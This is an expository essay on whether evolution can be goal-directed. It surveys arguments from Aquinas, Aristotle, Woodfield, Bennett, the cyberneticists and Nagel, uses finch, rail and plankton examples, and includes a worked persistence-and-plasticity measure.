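# Can evolution have goals? The dispute over whether goal-directedness requires understanding

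## What it would mean for evolution to have a goal

Evolution is the change in the inherited traits of populations over generations, and natural selection is the process that fits living things to their surroundings. Biology teachers warn their students early on that neither has a goal. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) opens with this warning, "Evolution is not goal directed", and notes that a web search for the phrase turns up several college course pages. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) states that selection "cannot have plans, goals, or intentions", and that an organism's need for a change cannot make selection produce it.

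Biologists often use the language of purpose. Darwin described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing" every variation, and conceded nine years later that the term "natural selection" seems to imply conscious choice. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives a present-day example, the explanation that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them. Such language was common in the news during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US National Center for Science Education collected reports in which the virus "wants" to escape the immune system or "tries" the next person. Freestone, in *Evolution Isn't Teleological, Writing About it Is*, thinks it is futile to purge such talk because language and narrative are full of agents and intentions.

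The studies that Gregory reviews give mixed evidence on whether purposive language misleads people. Tamir and Zohar found in 1991 that older high-school students could tell a purposive description used for convenience from a claim about causes. Moore and colleagues found in 2002 that undergraduates often could not.

The classroom warning also combines two claims. The first is that no mind planned or steered the history of life, and the second is that nothing in evolution is directed toward an outcome. McShea accepts the first but rejects the second, so the second needs its own argument.

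### Natural selection, and what would have the goal

Natural selection has three steps. First, individuals vary, because copying errors in DNA (mutations) and the reshuffling of existing variants keep producing differences, regardless of whether they will help. Second, offspring inherit some of these differences. Third, individuals with certain variants leave more offspring in a given environment than individuals with others, so those variants make up a larger share of the next generation.

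*Understanding Evolution*, a UCF textbook chapter, describes how Peter and Rosemary Grant watched average bill size change among the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a Galápagos island. The finches inherit differences in bill size. When heavy El Niño rains left few large, hard seeds and plenty of small, soft ones, small-billed birds survived and bred better, and the average bill shrank over the following years. In 1987 large seeds became more available and the shrinking stopped. The average had fallen because the population contained more small-billed birds, not because any finch's bill had changed size.

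Someone who says that "evolution" has a goal could mean that the goal belongs to the process of selection, a lineage, an organism, or a gene. The process of selection is the sorting itself, wherever it occurs. A lineage is a line of descent whose inherited traits the sorting changes, such as the Daphne Major finches followed through time. In this example, an organism is a single finch, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that many finches carry copies of.

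A lineage and the individual organisms in it need not have the same goals. McShea describes a lineage of rails, ground-feeding birds, that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, and the lineage lost the power of flight. The sea then covered Aldabra and the flightless birds died out. After the island re-emerged, the same Madagascan species colonised it again, and its descendants also lost flight. Individual rails looked for food and nesting places, but none of them was trying to become flightless. If the loss of flight was a goal at all, it was a goal of the lineage rather than of any individual bird. Similarly, a swallow flying south may have the goal of reaching a warmer place, but we can't infer from this what goal, if any, swallows have as a lineage.

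What benefits a gene can also harm the organism that carries it. Okasha's example is a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, in which some males carry an X chromosome with "sperm killer" genes. These males produce no sperm bearing a Y chromosome, and far fewer viable sperm overall. The trait evolved despite harming the fly because it benefits the X chromosome, which is in all the sperm that remain.

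Selection favours different bodies at different times and places, so the goal of selection itself could hardly be any particular kind of body. On Daphne Major, for example, selection shrank finches' bills for a few years and then stopped.

One may doubt that a lineage is unified enough to have a goal. McShea draws on the philosopher David Hull, who argued in the 1970s that a species is a kind of individual, mainly because it has a reasonably definite beginning and end, even though its members are scattered in space. Other philosophers have disputed this, but McShea needs only a weak version of it, in which the members of a lineage respond to their surroundings similarly enough to change together.

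### Results, functions and goals

A result is whatever comes about. Smaller bills were a result of the El Niño rains, but that alone doesn't show whether anything was directed toward them. TalkOrigins, an online archive of essays on evolution, contrasts a stockbroker, whose goal is to make the best profit, with a stock market, which has only outcomes.

A function is what a part or trait is for. Okasha remarks that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. On the most widely used account, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there now.

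A goal is an outcome that a system is directed toward and may fail to reach. For example, a salmon keeps swimming toward the stream where it hatched even when the stream has dried up. Such cases of a missing goal distinguish goals from results, because a result has to occur. They distinguish goals less well from functions, because a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so. Goals and functions differ more clearly in what can have them, since any trait may have a function but only processes, behaviours and whole systems are candidates for goals.

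Even the distinction between functions and goals is disputed when applied to evolution. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that static properties have functions and behaviour has goals. McShea points out that lineages do not behave in the sense of moving muscles, so Wright's distinction would exclude them without any investigation. He prefers to call goal-directedness a feature of processes and function a feature of what they produce. A trend toward flight is then a candidate for having a goal, and the wing it produces has a function. That seems fair as long as the trend is treated only as a candidate, since a wing's usefulness is no evidence that the lineage was ever directed toward having one.

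Wright also gave an example of a behaviour whose goal differs from its function. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of a day. He wrote that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial light can show. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

Harris's *The role of endogenous rhythms in vertical migration* describes an experiment of this kind that he published with Wolfe in 1955. They photographed a population in a tank of water clouded with dilute Indian ink while the light overhead brightened and dimmed in a cycle. The animals went through their full daily migration on whatever schedule the light followed, provided a cycle lasted at least two hours. Throughout each artificial day, the light intensity at their average depth stayed constant.

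Wright was right about the light but probably wrong about the oxygen. Okasha calls oxygen an unlikely reason for the migration, and the leading explanation is that migrating keeps plankton away from predators. More recent work supports this explanation. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* (2022) treats light as the dominant immediate cue and the daytime descent as a way of avoiding predators. *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* (2026) adds protection from ultraviolet radiation as another benefit.

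The corrected biology makes the goal and the function a little harder to separate in this example. Okasha observes that where a behaviour brings about its goal, and the goal in turn brings about the benefit, selection has favoured both, and which one we call the function is partly a matter of convention. In Wright's version, oxygen was only correlated with light. But dim water helps hide plankton from fish that hunt by sight, so one could say that staying in dim water is both the goal and the function. The two can still be distinguished in the tank, where the animals followed the light even though this did not help them escape fish.

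### What "understanding" may mean

Many people deny that evolution has goals on the grounds that nothing in it understands a goal. But "understand" has a range of senses, which can be roughly ordered from something close to a reflex up to a considered plan.

At the lowest level, a system reacts to a cue. An insect can fly toward a light without any internal representation of where it will end up. Such behaviour can look much cleverer than it is. *Portia* spiders appear to survey the ground before setting out, and they reach their prey by detours that take it out of sight. But Okasha reports experiments showing that the spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, without planning.

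At the next level, a system represents an outcome, meaning it has an inner state that stands for the outcome and can be wrong. A rat may expect food when it presses a lever, and if the experimenter has emptied the feeder, the rat is mistaken. None of this requires consciousness. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of the brain whose workings the animal is unaware of.

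A system may also represent an outcome as something to bring about. It then uses this representation as a target, comparing it with how things stand and acting to reduce the difference. Unlike an expectation, which is correct or incorrect, the representation is satisfied or unsatisfied. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson has proposed a test for this. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then conditions it to dislike that food. If the rat keeps pressing as before, the pressing is a habit. If it presses less, it had been pressing to get the food. Dickinson also requires the animal to be sensitive to the causal link between its action and the reward, and argues that rats meet both requirements. Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict, since an animal might act on something like a desire without being able to learn how causes and rewards connect.

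The most demanding requirement is conceptual or conscious understanding. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1982 that beliefs and desires require language, which would leave every non-human animal without them. Few scientists who study animal behaviour agree. Awareness is a separate requirement from having concepts, though people often treat them as the same.

Unless qualified, "understanding a goal" will mean having an inner state that represents the outcome, can misrepresent it, and steers what the system does. This is the kind of understanding Dickinson's test is meant to detect.

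Much of the dispute about evolution depends on how much understanding a goal requires, so two biologists could agree on all the facts about a lineage and still disagree about whether it has goals. If reacting to a cue is enough, a lineage arguably has goals, since the average bill size of the finches on Daphne Major changed with the supply of seeds. If a goal requires a representation, a lineage has goals only if something in it, perhaps its DNA, represents an outcome. If a goal requires concepts or consciousness, lineages and plankton don't have goals, and on Davidson's view neither do rats.

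### The word "teleonomy"

Biologists once hoped that a new word would clear up the trouble with "teleology", the explanation of a thing by the end it serves. By the middle of the twentieth century the old word had bad associations, which Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace to writers such as Hans Driesch, who explained the growth of embryos by a special organising principle in living things, and Henri Bergson, who held that a vital impulse drives evolution. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead, so that biologists could recognise that an animal's activities are directed at ends without implying that the ends help to cause those activities. Pittendrigh blamed that idea on Aristotle. Dresow and Love think this was a mistake, because Aristotle distinguished a thing's purpose from what produces it.

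Pittendrigh tied the new term, teleonomy, to the organisation of living things. Populations lack that kind of organisation, so evolution itself did not qualify. Ernst Mayr, who did much to spread the term, also excluded evolution, arguing that no program guides it. McShea objects that both men settle by definition whether lineages can have goals.

Other biologists then used the word in different ways. In 1966, George Williams used it to name the study of what traits are for. In 1971, Jacques Monod applied it to the purpose, or "project", that he thought every living thing has, and to the anatomy that serves it. Mayr objected that this was just adaptation under another name. Dresow and Love conclude that "teleonomy" is basically a synonym for goal-directedness, and that nobody agrees on what it covers. On their account, it served biologists who wanted to study adaptation while distancing themselves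 from explanations by purpose. That need faded from the 1970s, when Wright and other philosophers argued that selection supports a respectable explanation of this type, in which a trait exists because of what earlier copies of it did.

Okasha is kinder to the original aim, which was to keep the purposiveness of organisms while giving up the idea that evolution follows a plan. But the word never told anyone what makes a system goal-directed. On that there are five main views:

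- A goal needs an agent that grasps it, and because neither selection nor a lineage grasps anything, evolution has no goals in the literal sense.
- A goal is a matter of how a system behaves, returning to its course after disturbances and reaching the same outcome from many starting points, and a lineage can behave in this way, as McShea holds that lineages do in most evolutionary trends.
- Natural selection gives living things and their parts real purposes, which nobody has to understand.
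- Genetic information can be right or wrong about the world or about what an organism should become, and this amounts to a rudimentary understanding.
- Talk of goals is a useful way of describing what evolves, and it can be useful without being literally true.

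## The case that a goal needs an agent that grasps it

People who deny that evolution has goals often assume that a goal exists only if someone or something grasps it. The theologian Thomas Aquinas used a version of this assumption in the thirteenth century to argue for the existence of God in *Summa Theologica*.

### The archer and the shipbuilder

Aquinas observed that things without intelligence always, or nearly always, act in the same way, and that this way achieves the best result. He thought this was too regular to be luck, and inferred that they act for an end. But he held that a thing without intelligence cannot move toward an end unless someone with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concluded that an intelligent being directs all natural things, and that this being is God.

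Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, points out that Aquinas gives no reason in this passage for thinking that unintelligent things need a director. He gave one in *Man's Ultimate End*, a later part of the same work, where he argued that an agent must be fixed on some effect, or it would not do one thing rather than another. The will fixes people on an effect, and a natural inclination does the same for other things. But a thing with no idea of an end cannot order itself toward one, so something else must do it. Weigel adds that the comparison with an arrow can be misleading, because an arrow gets its direction from outside, whereas Aquinas thought that natural things tend toward their ends because of what they are, as oaks produce acorns. He brought in a mind to explain why they have such tendencies.

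Aquinas allowed that mindless things have ends, but only if a mind directs them. In *That every Agent acts to some End*, he wrote that it makes no difference whether a thing knows its end, because the target is the archer's end and also the end of the arrow's motion.

Aquinas reasoned that nature has ends and so must have a director. A biologist who agrees that ends require a director can conclude instead that evolution has no ends, because it has no director. William of Ockham moved toward this conclusion in the century after Aquinas. Weigel notes that Ockham held that explanations by purpose do not apply to natural things that lack intelligence.

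Aristotle rejected the requirement some 1,600 years before Aquinas, in the same chapter of his *Physics* that Aquinas's argument draws on. Swallows build nests, spiders spin webs and plants grow leaves that shade their fruit, all without first inquiring or deliberating. Aristotle thought it absurd to deny a purpose just because we do not see anything deliberating. He added that even craft does not deliberate, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature.

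This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a goal requires deliberation, since a practised typist means to type a word without deliberating about each key. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks that a goal requires only a representation. The typist presumably has an inner state that represents the word, and wood with the art of shipbuilding in it might need such a state too.

Aristotle also considered an idea that resembles natural selection. Empedocles had suggested that the parts of animals came together by chance, and that only the animals whose parts happened to fit survived. Aristotle answered that teeth grow in the same way always or nearly always, unlike the results of chance, so they must be for an end. Aquinas relied on the same choice between chance and purpose. But inheritance can also explain the regularity, since a useful arrangement that first arose by chance can recur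 in every later generation.

### Wanting and believing

Woodfield (1976) worked out a modern version of the view in detail. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983), in a review of his book, illustrate it with a man, Pedro, who takes an antibiotic to cure his flu. On Woodfield's analysis, this means that Pedro took the antibiotic because he wanted to cure his flu and believed that the antibiotic would help. Pedro's belief is false, since antibiotics do nothing against flu, but he still has the goal of curing it.

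Counterexamples led Woodfield to a longer version. Pedro's want and belief must start and sustain a further want, to take the antibiotic. Once he also believes the moment is right, this further want must produce an inner state that controls his taking it. This excludes, for example, the case of a man whose worry about his flu makes his hand shake so much that a pill falls into his mouth.

Taken literally, the analysis would deny goals to plants, simple animals and machines. Woodfield therefore distinguished a core concept of a goal, which involves wanting, from a broader one that covers any behaviour produced by an inner state sufficiently like wanting. He was willing to exclude thermostats from both. He suggested that we readily say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm partly because its builder had that purpose and we project it onto the device.

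The broader concept is the weak point. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, objected that nothing in a tadpole usefully resembles a desire to become a frog. Woodfield could accept this and say that tadpoles develop without having the goal of becoming frogs. But he still has to say how closely something must resemble a desire to count. A loose standard may admit the thermostat after all, while a strict one may limit goals to animals with fairly complex brains. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept the analysis but complain that wanting and believing may be as puzzling as the purposive behaviour they are meant to explain.

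Woodfield also hoped to analyze all purposive statements with one idea, that something happens because it is good. A heart, for example, beats because circulating the blood is good for the animal. To include Pedro's case, Woodfield rephrased "Pedro wanted to cure his flu" as "Pedro believed that curing his flu would be good". He had to give "believed" and "good" special senses, because people often want things, such as cigarettes, that they do not believe are good for them.

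Nissen (1984), in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, argued that Woodfield's scheme does not unify anything. It conflates being good with appearing good, though something can be either without the other. "Good" also means "beneficial" when we talk about hearts but "desired" when we talk about Pedro. Nissen argued that substituting "desired" in Pedro's case makes the analysis incoherent, because wanting a cure would then mean believing that the cure is desired, which explains wanting by wanting. He also thought that the special sense of "believes" made nonsense of Pedro's other belief, that the antibiotic would help, and he denied that people desire all their goals.

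Most of these objections count against applying one formula to both hearts and people, but don't affect the original account of Pedro. The objection that people don't desire all their goals is more serious. A conscript who digs a trench under orders has the goal of finishing it, though he may have no desire for a trench. Woodfield could reply that the conscript wants to finish in the weak sense that something in him drives him to do it. But weakening the sense of wanting also reduces what a system needs in order to have a goal.

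Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who works on biological functions, notes that Woodfield set out to find when we may use sentences containing "in order to". Even a perfect account of those sentences would explain only what people mean by them. A biologist could accept it and still propose that some mindless processes share an important property with purposive action. To rule that out, we need arguments about goals themselves.

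### The argument from backward causation

One such argument begins from the order of causes in time:

1. When we explain behaviour by its goal, we explain it by an outcome that has not yet happened.
2. A later event cannot cause an earlier one.
3. A present representation of the outcome can cause present behaviour.
4. So behaviour has a goal only if a representation of the outcome causes it.

In *Man's Ultimate End*, Aquinas asked how an end can be a cause if causes come first and ends come last. He replied that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention. For example, Pedro's present wish to be cured can make him take an antibiotic, even though tomorrow's cure does not. Okasha reports that Nagel rejected the view that a goal needs an agent that grasps it, but granted that solving this problem was one of its attractions.

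The conclusion does not follow, because something other than a representation could also guide a present process toward a future outcome. Mayr thought that a genetic program did this, since the program exists before the process it guides. Okasha considers "program" at best a metaphor, because the activity of genes depends so much on their surroundings. Even if Okasha is right about genes, a program of the kind Mayr described would solve the problem of timing if one existed.

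Tugby, in *Teleology*, offers a different solution. A knife can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. In that case there is no future cutting to cause anything in the present, so the statement about its function must be at least partly about what the knife can do now. Explanations by selection, such as that of the finches' shrinking bills, instead cite past events and no future ones.

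The argument shows only that a goal-directed process must have its causes in the present or the past, as every process does. It therefore gives no reason to think that a goal needs a mind, or even a representation.

### The empty mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why this was a problem for R. B. Braithwaite and others, who had tried to define goals by behaviour alone. On their account, roughly, a system has a goal if observers have seen systems of its kind reach the same outcome by various routes and despite disturbances. Nissen later called these "trial and success" theories, because they don't allow for goals that are never reached. For example, a badly adjusted machine may overshoot its target every time, and a fish may struggle in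 a net it will never escape.

The missing goal suggests this argument for representations:

1. The cat's crouching is aimed at catching a mouse, although no mouse comes out and there may be none in the hole.
2. An event that never happens cannot be what gives the crouching its aim.
3. A representation can stand for something that does not exist or never happens.
4. So the crouching gets its aim from a representation of catching a mouse.

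Tugby shows how hard it is to define a goal by what the cat would have done, as an opponent will naturally propose. On this proposal, the cat at the empty hole is hunting a mouse because it would have chased and caught one that came out. But suppose the cat's owner is ready to offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appears. The cat would then forget the mouse, yet it is hunting a mouse now. Nissen had used similar examples, such as a man who means to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

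One could require the cat to keep the relevant inner properties long enough to finish the hunt. This deals with the salmon, which changes what the cat wants, but obstacles can also lie outside the animal. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that means to kill but always misses because its prey casts shadows that disorient it. One could add that the animal would succeed if no obstacle got in its way. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents success, it is trivially true that the animal would succeed without one.

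These failures do not prove that the cat has a representation, because similar problems arise for things that obviously have none. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher C. B. Martin, in which someone connects a live wire to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, even though no current would flow if we touched it with a conductor. Nobody concludes that the wire represents the current. Tugby suggests that directedness may likewise be a real property of a system, one that explains what the system would do but is not the same thing as what it would do.

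I find this a fair reply to the argument but an incomplete account of goals.

A glass tends to break when dropped, but breaking is not its goal, so Tugby still has to say which tendencies count as goals. Selection offers another way to explain how a cat can aim at a mouse that isn't there. If earlier cats caught mice by crouching at holes, that history might give this cat's crouching its aim, whether or not the cat has a mouse in mind. The empty mousehole does show that a record of the system's own successes is not enough to give it a goal.

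### Mouse or cream

Scheffler drew a second problem from the same cat. If a mouse appeared, the cat would go after it, but if a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after that too. Why, then, should we say that it is waiting for a mouse and not for cream? Success would not remove the difficulty entirely. A cat that catches a mouse has also caught something small and warm, and has rid the kitchen of a pest. The argument runs as follows:

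1. Everything the cat does, and everything it would do, fits several different goals.
2. The cat has one of these goals and lacks the others.
3. A representation can stand for catching a mouse without standing for getting cream or ridding the kitchen of a pest.
4. So a representation settles which goal the cat has.

Okasha finds this kind of consideration persuasive. He thinks that a system's behaviour leaves its goal badly underdetermined, and that we do better to look for something inside the system. He adds that some people pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and that when an attempt fails they may try another way, change their goal or give up. Their behaviour need not show much persistence or plasticity. He suggests that we count it as purposive because it comes from a representation of a goal.

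Experiments can reduce the number of candidate goals without looking inside the animal, as Harris and Wolfe's tank experiment did for plankton. But no experiment can separate properties that always occur together, and we can have a method for discovering a goal without knowing what makes it the goal. Okasha makes this last point against Nagel, who inferred too quickly what goals are from how we recognise them.

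A more serious difficulty is that representations also need interpreting. Some state in the cat's brain may guide its hunting, but we still have to explain why that state stands for mice rather than for small moving things or food. Appealing to what the cat would chase brings back the problem of the mouse and the cream. Appealing to its evolutionary history may not help either, since the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot settle which of these descriptions is correct. The cat's goal may simply be less precise than our words for it, in which case the cat was never waiting for a mouse as opposed to other prey.

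Even so, this argument gives representations better support than the other two do. People have goals that differ only in how they conceive of the outcome. A man may want to meet the new mayor but not his old rival, because he does not know that they are the same person. It is hard to see what could distinguish these goals except a representation. Okasha thinks that a representation of the goal also guides some animal behaviour, though not all. Tugby objects that simple systems can hardly have such inner states in a literal sense. A defender of the view can agree and conclude that simple systems have no goals.

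### What is good for a system

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers a marble in a bowl. Wherever we release the marble, it ends up at the bottom, and if we nudge it, it returns. It shows both plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Making the system more complex does not seem to give it one. Bedau imagines a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet, so that two independent forces restore it to rest, and a far more elaborate one whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but neither has a goal.

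He then imagines a creature that keeps its balance by means of an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The physics is unchanged, but the marble's movement now contributes to one of the creature's goals. Bedau thinks the difference lies in value, because keeping its balance is good for the creature. One can extend his reasoning into an argument that goals need minds:

1. A marble in a bowl has no goal, and making the arrangement more complicated does not give it one.
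2. The marble's movement comes to serve a goal when it benefits a creature.
3. So a goal must involve something that is good for someone or something.
4. Things can be good only for a being with a mind.
5. So a goal needs a mind.

Bedau rejects the claim that only beings with minds can benefit. On his account, water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, such as surviving and flourishing, which do not depend on what anyone else values. The plant does not have to take an interest in the water. He contrasts the plant with a whirlpool in a draining bath, which would vanish without a steady supply of water but cannot be better or worse off.

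Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the norms of behaviour in the way living systems maintain themselves, which would give plants a standard of success without giving them minds. Others hold that value exists only because conscious beings project it onto the world. Bedau replies that anyone who accepts this can say the same about goals. Goals would then depend on the observer's mind, and a plant would be as good a candidate for having them as a cat.

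Some goals also probably don't benefit the system that has them. Woodfield imagined a calf with a genetic defect that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. He thought that sucking the tail was the calf's goal, even though it does the calf no good. Replying that the tail must at least seem good to the calf would be circular, because something can seem good to a calf only if the calf already represents it in some way, and the argument was supposed to establish that representation. Nissen's distinction between being good and appearing good applies here too. Goals that depend on what is good for a system don't require a mind. If goals depend instead on what appears good to the system, value adds little to Woodfield's appeal to wanting.

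### Bennett's thermostat

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that we should reject an explanation of behaviour by thoughts and wants as false, however stimulating it may be, when a mechanical rule covers everything it covers. For example, we could say that a thermostat wants to keep a room close to 68 degrees and does what it thinks will achieve this. But the rule that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70 covers the same behaviour without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal.

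Bennett proposes a "unity condition", under which a system genuinely has thoughts and wants only if they bring together a range of its behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. An animal looking for food may run, climb, dig, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These cases have nothing obvious in common except that the animal had evidence that what it did would get it food. If we treat food as its goal, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we cannot say how. A chameleon that shoots out its tongue at a fly also looks purposive, but Bennett thinks we would withdraw that description if we found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement.

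Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its wants because scientists discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, thought that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still really be trying to catch them. Bennett answered that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, there is no strong intuition that it is pursuing a goal. But if it responds to a wide variety of cues, he said, it satisfies his condition.

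Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, which seems right, but it is a condition on thoughts and wants. Someone who believes that a goal can exist without either may say that the thermostat has a goal and that its mechanism explains how it reaches that goal. Bennett's example shows that explanations in terms of thoughts and wants need to be justified, but not that every goal requires thoughts and wants.

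### Results without goals

On the view that a goal needs an agent that grasps it, evolution has results but no goals, because natural selection has no representation of an outcome. While finches' bills were shrinking on Daphne Major, nothing compared the average bill with a preferred size and corrected the difference. A pigeon breeder also sorts birds over generations, but she has an idea of the bird she wants. The goal is hers, just as the archer in Aquinas's example supplies the arrow's aim. On this view, if the sorting continued without her, it would no longer have a goal.

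The rails of Aldabra are harder to dismiss, because their lineage reached the same outcome twice. The sea could have returned early the second time and drowned the birds while they could still fly a little. Would the lineage already have been directed toward flightlessness, which would make this a missing goal, or would it merely have been changing? If it was directed toward something, was the goal to lose flight, save energy or produce more young? A defender of the view will say that only a representation could answer these questions, and that neither the birds nor selection had one. Appealing to value gives no clear answer either, because losing flight presumably helped individual rails to breed but left the lineage helpless against the sea.

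Evolution does not fail Bennett's test merely because a single rule covers every case of natural selection. The rule, that inherited variants become more common when their bearers leave more offspring because of them, makes evolution look like the thermostat. But it groups cases by what they lead to, and the physical means are as varied as soft seeds and safe islands. An animal's search for food has the same kind of unity. Bennett also requires the system to act as it does because it thinks the act will achieve the goal. Evolution fails this requirement, since neither selection nor a lineage thinks.

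Okasha holds that Darwinism forces us to deny that evolution is in any sense goal-directed. Darwin's theory removes the need for a planner, but it rules out goals only if a goal requires a representation. The arguments support this requirement best for goals as finely specified as human ones. Coarser goals could depend on tendencies, history or benefit instead. It also matters where one looks for the representation, because selection itself contains no record of where it is heading, while the lineages it changes pass on DNA. Whether DNA represents anything is a separate question.

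## The case that goals are patterns of behaviour, which a lineage can show

A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship has no mind, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) held in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that it is purposeful in its own right because of the way it behaves. Aquinas would presumably have treated it like an arrow, whose goal belongs to the archer. Later writers applied the 1943 paper's idea to kidneys and embryos, and McShea has applied it to lineages, including the flightless rails of Aldabra.

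### Feedback and the homing torpedo

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 essay to a wartime device that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build for anti-aircraft gunners. The device was meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the difference between the present state and a goal.

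A homing torpedo closes in on a ship by repeating a short cycle. A sensor picks up the ship's sound and registers how far off course the torpedo is. A controller turns the rudder to reduce this error, which changes what the sensor picks up next. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the error produces a change that makes the error smaller. In positive feedback, the output adds to the input instead, as it does in some amplifiers.

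Feedback can also make a machine miss. If the torpedo turns too sharply, it overshoots, registers a larger error on the other side and turns back harder. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

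They did not think that every useful machine has a goal. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but it does not move toward a final state. A machine's goal can also differ from its maker's. Tugby reports a later example from Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that pursues people its designer never meant it to kill. This is a problem for the view that machines get their goals from people, since nobody gave the weapon that target.

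The essay counts behaviour as purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, a definition Rosenblueth and colleagues admit is vague. For more precision, they reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that negative feedback controls. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its nerves to correct the movement on the way, so on their classification the strike can be purposeful without being teleological.

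Selection on Daphne Major works a little like feedback, since the pressure on bills to shrink weakens as their average size approaches the best size for the seeds. But the island has nothing like the torpedo's sensor, so it matters whether a goal requires particular parts or only a particular pattern of behaviour.

### Persistence and plasticity

Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and later Nagel defined goal-directedness as a pattern of behaviour. Okasha reports that Sommerhoff wanted an account that would apply equally to people, living things without intentions, and machines. The account uses two properties, persistence and plasticity. A system shows persistence if it returns to a course toward an outcome after a disturbance, and plasticity if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points or by many routes.

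A standard example is the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. Bedau describes how the kidneys take water out of the blood while the muscles release water into it. If an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the blood is back near 90%.

Nagel stated the idea more formally, as Tugby explains. Suppose a system is in its goal state, and one part changes in a way that would take the system out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if the other parts then change so as to keep it there or bring it back. The wider the range of changes it can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

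One can turn this into a simple measure. Let X be the set of states a system may start in, and let G be the goal region, the set of states that count as reaching the goal. Then:

- plasticity = (number of starts in X from which the system ends up in G) ÷ (number of starts in X)
- persistence = (number of disturbances after which it still ends up in G) ÷ (number of disturbances tried)

Suppose a bacterium is in a narrow tube with positions numbered from 1 upward. Food lies at positions 9 and 10, which are the goal region, and traces of it spread back as far as position 4. Where the bacterium can detect these traces, it moves one position a second toward 10, where it stops. Elsewhere it stays still. If we start it at each position from 1 to 10, it reaches the food from positions 4 to 10. That is seven starts out of ten, so its plasticity is 0.7. Then, in four separate trials, we start it at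 5 and, when it reaches 6, knock it back by one, two, three or four positions. It recovers from the two smaller knocks, but the two larger ones push it out of range of the traces, so its persistence is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

By contrast, a current carries a speck of dust exactly five positions along the same tube, wherever it starts. The speck reaches the food only if it starts at position 4 or 5. If it starts at 5 and gets the same knocks at 6, the current still carries it four more positions, so it reaches the food only after the smallest knock.

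| System | Plasticity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium in a food gradient | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Speck of dust in a current | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Marble in a bowl | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The measure correctly separates the bacterium from the dust, but a marble in a bowl scores higher than either. If we divide the bowl into ten positions, with the two lowest in the middle as the goal region, the marble gets there from all ten and returns after all four knocks. The figures depend on which starts and disturbances we choose, and a longer tube or a harder knock would change them, but no reasonable choice makes the marble do badly.

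### Nagel's attempt to exclude the marble

Nagel did not want his account to attribute goals to a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, so he added a condition he called orthogonality, which requires the variables that govern a system to be independent of one another. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps an engine's speed steady by controlling how much steam enters it. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. They depend on each other only because somebody connected them. In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of motion tie the force that pushes the marble back to the force that displaced it.

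Bedau tried several ways to make this condition precise and found that none of them works. If the condition requires only that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it requires the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other, it excludes too much, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood without coordinating directly. It also can't require the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones, because a goal-directed system that works properly makes them match.

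Nagel finally proposed that the variables must be independent apart from the match that the system itself produces, as they are when a governor is disconnected. Bedau replied that we can also break a bowl that holds a marble. The marble then no longer returns when we push it, so the match there also depended on the arrangement of the parts.

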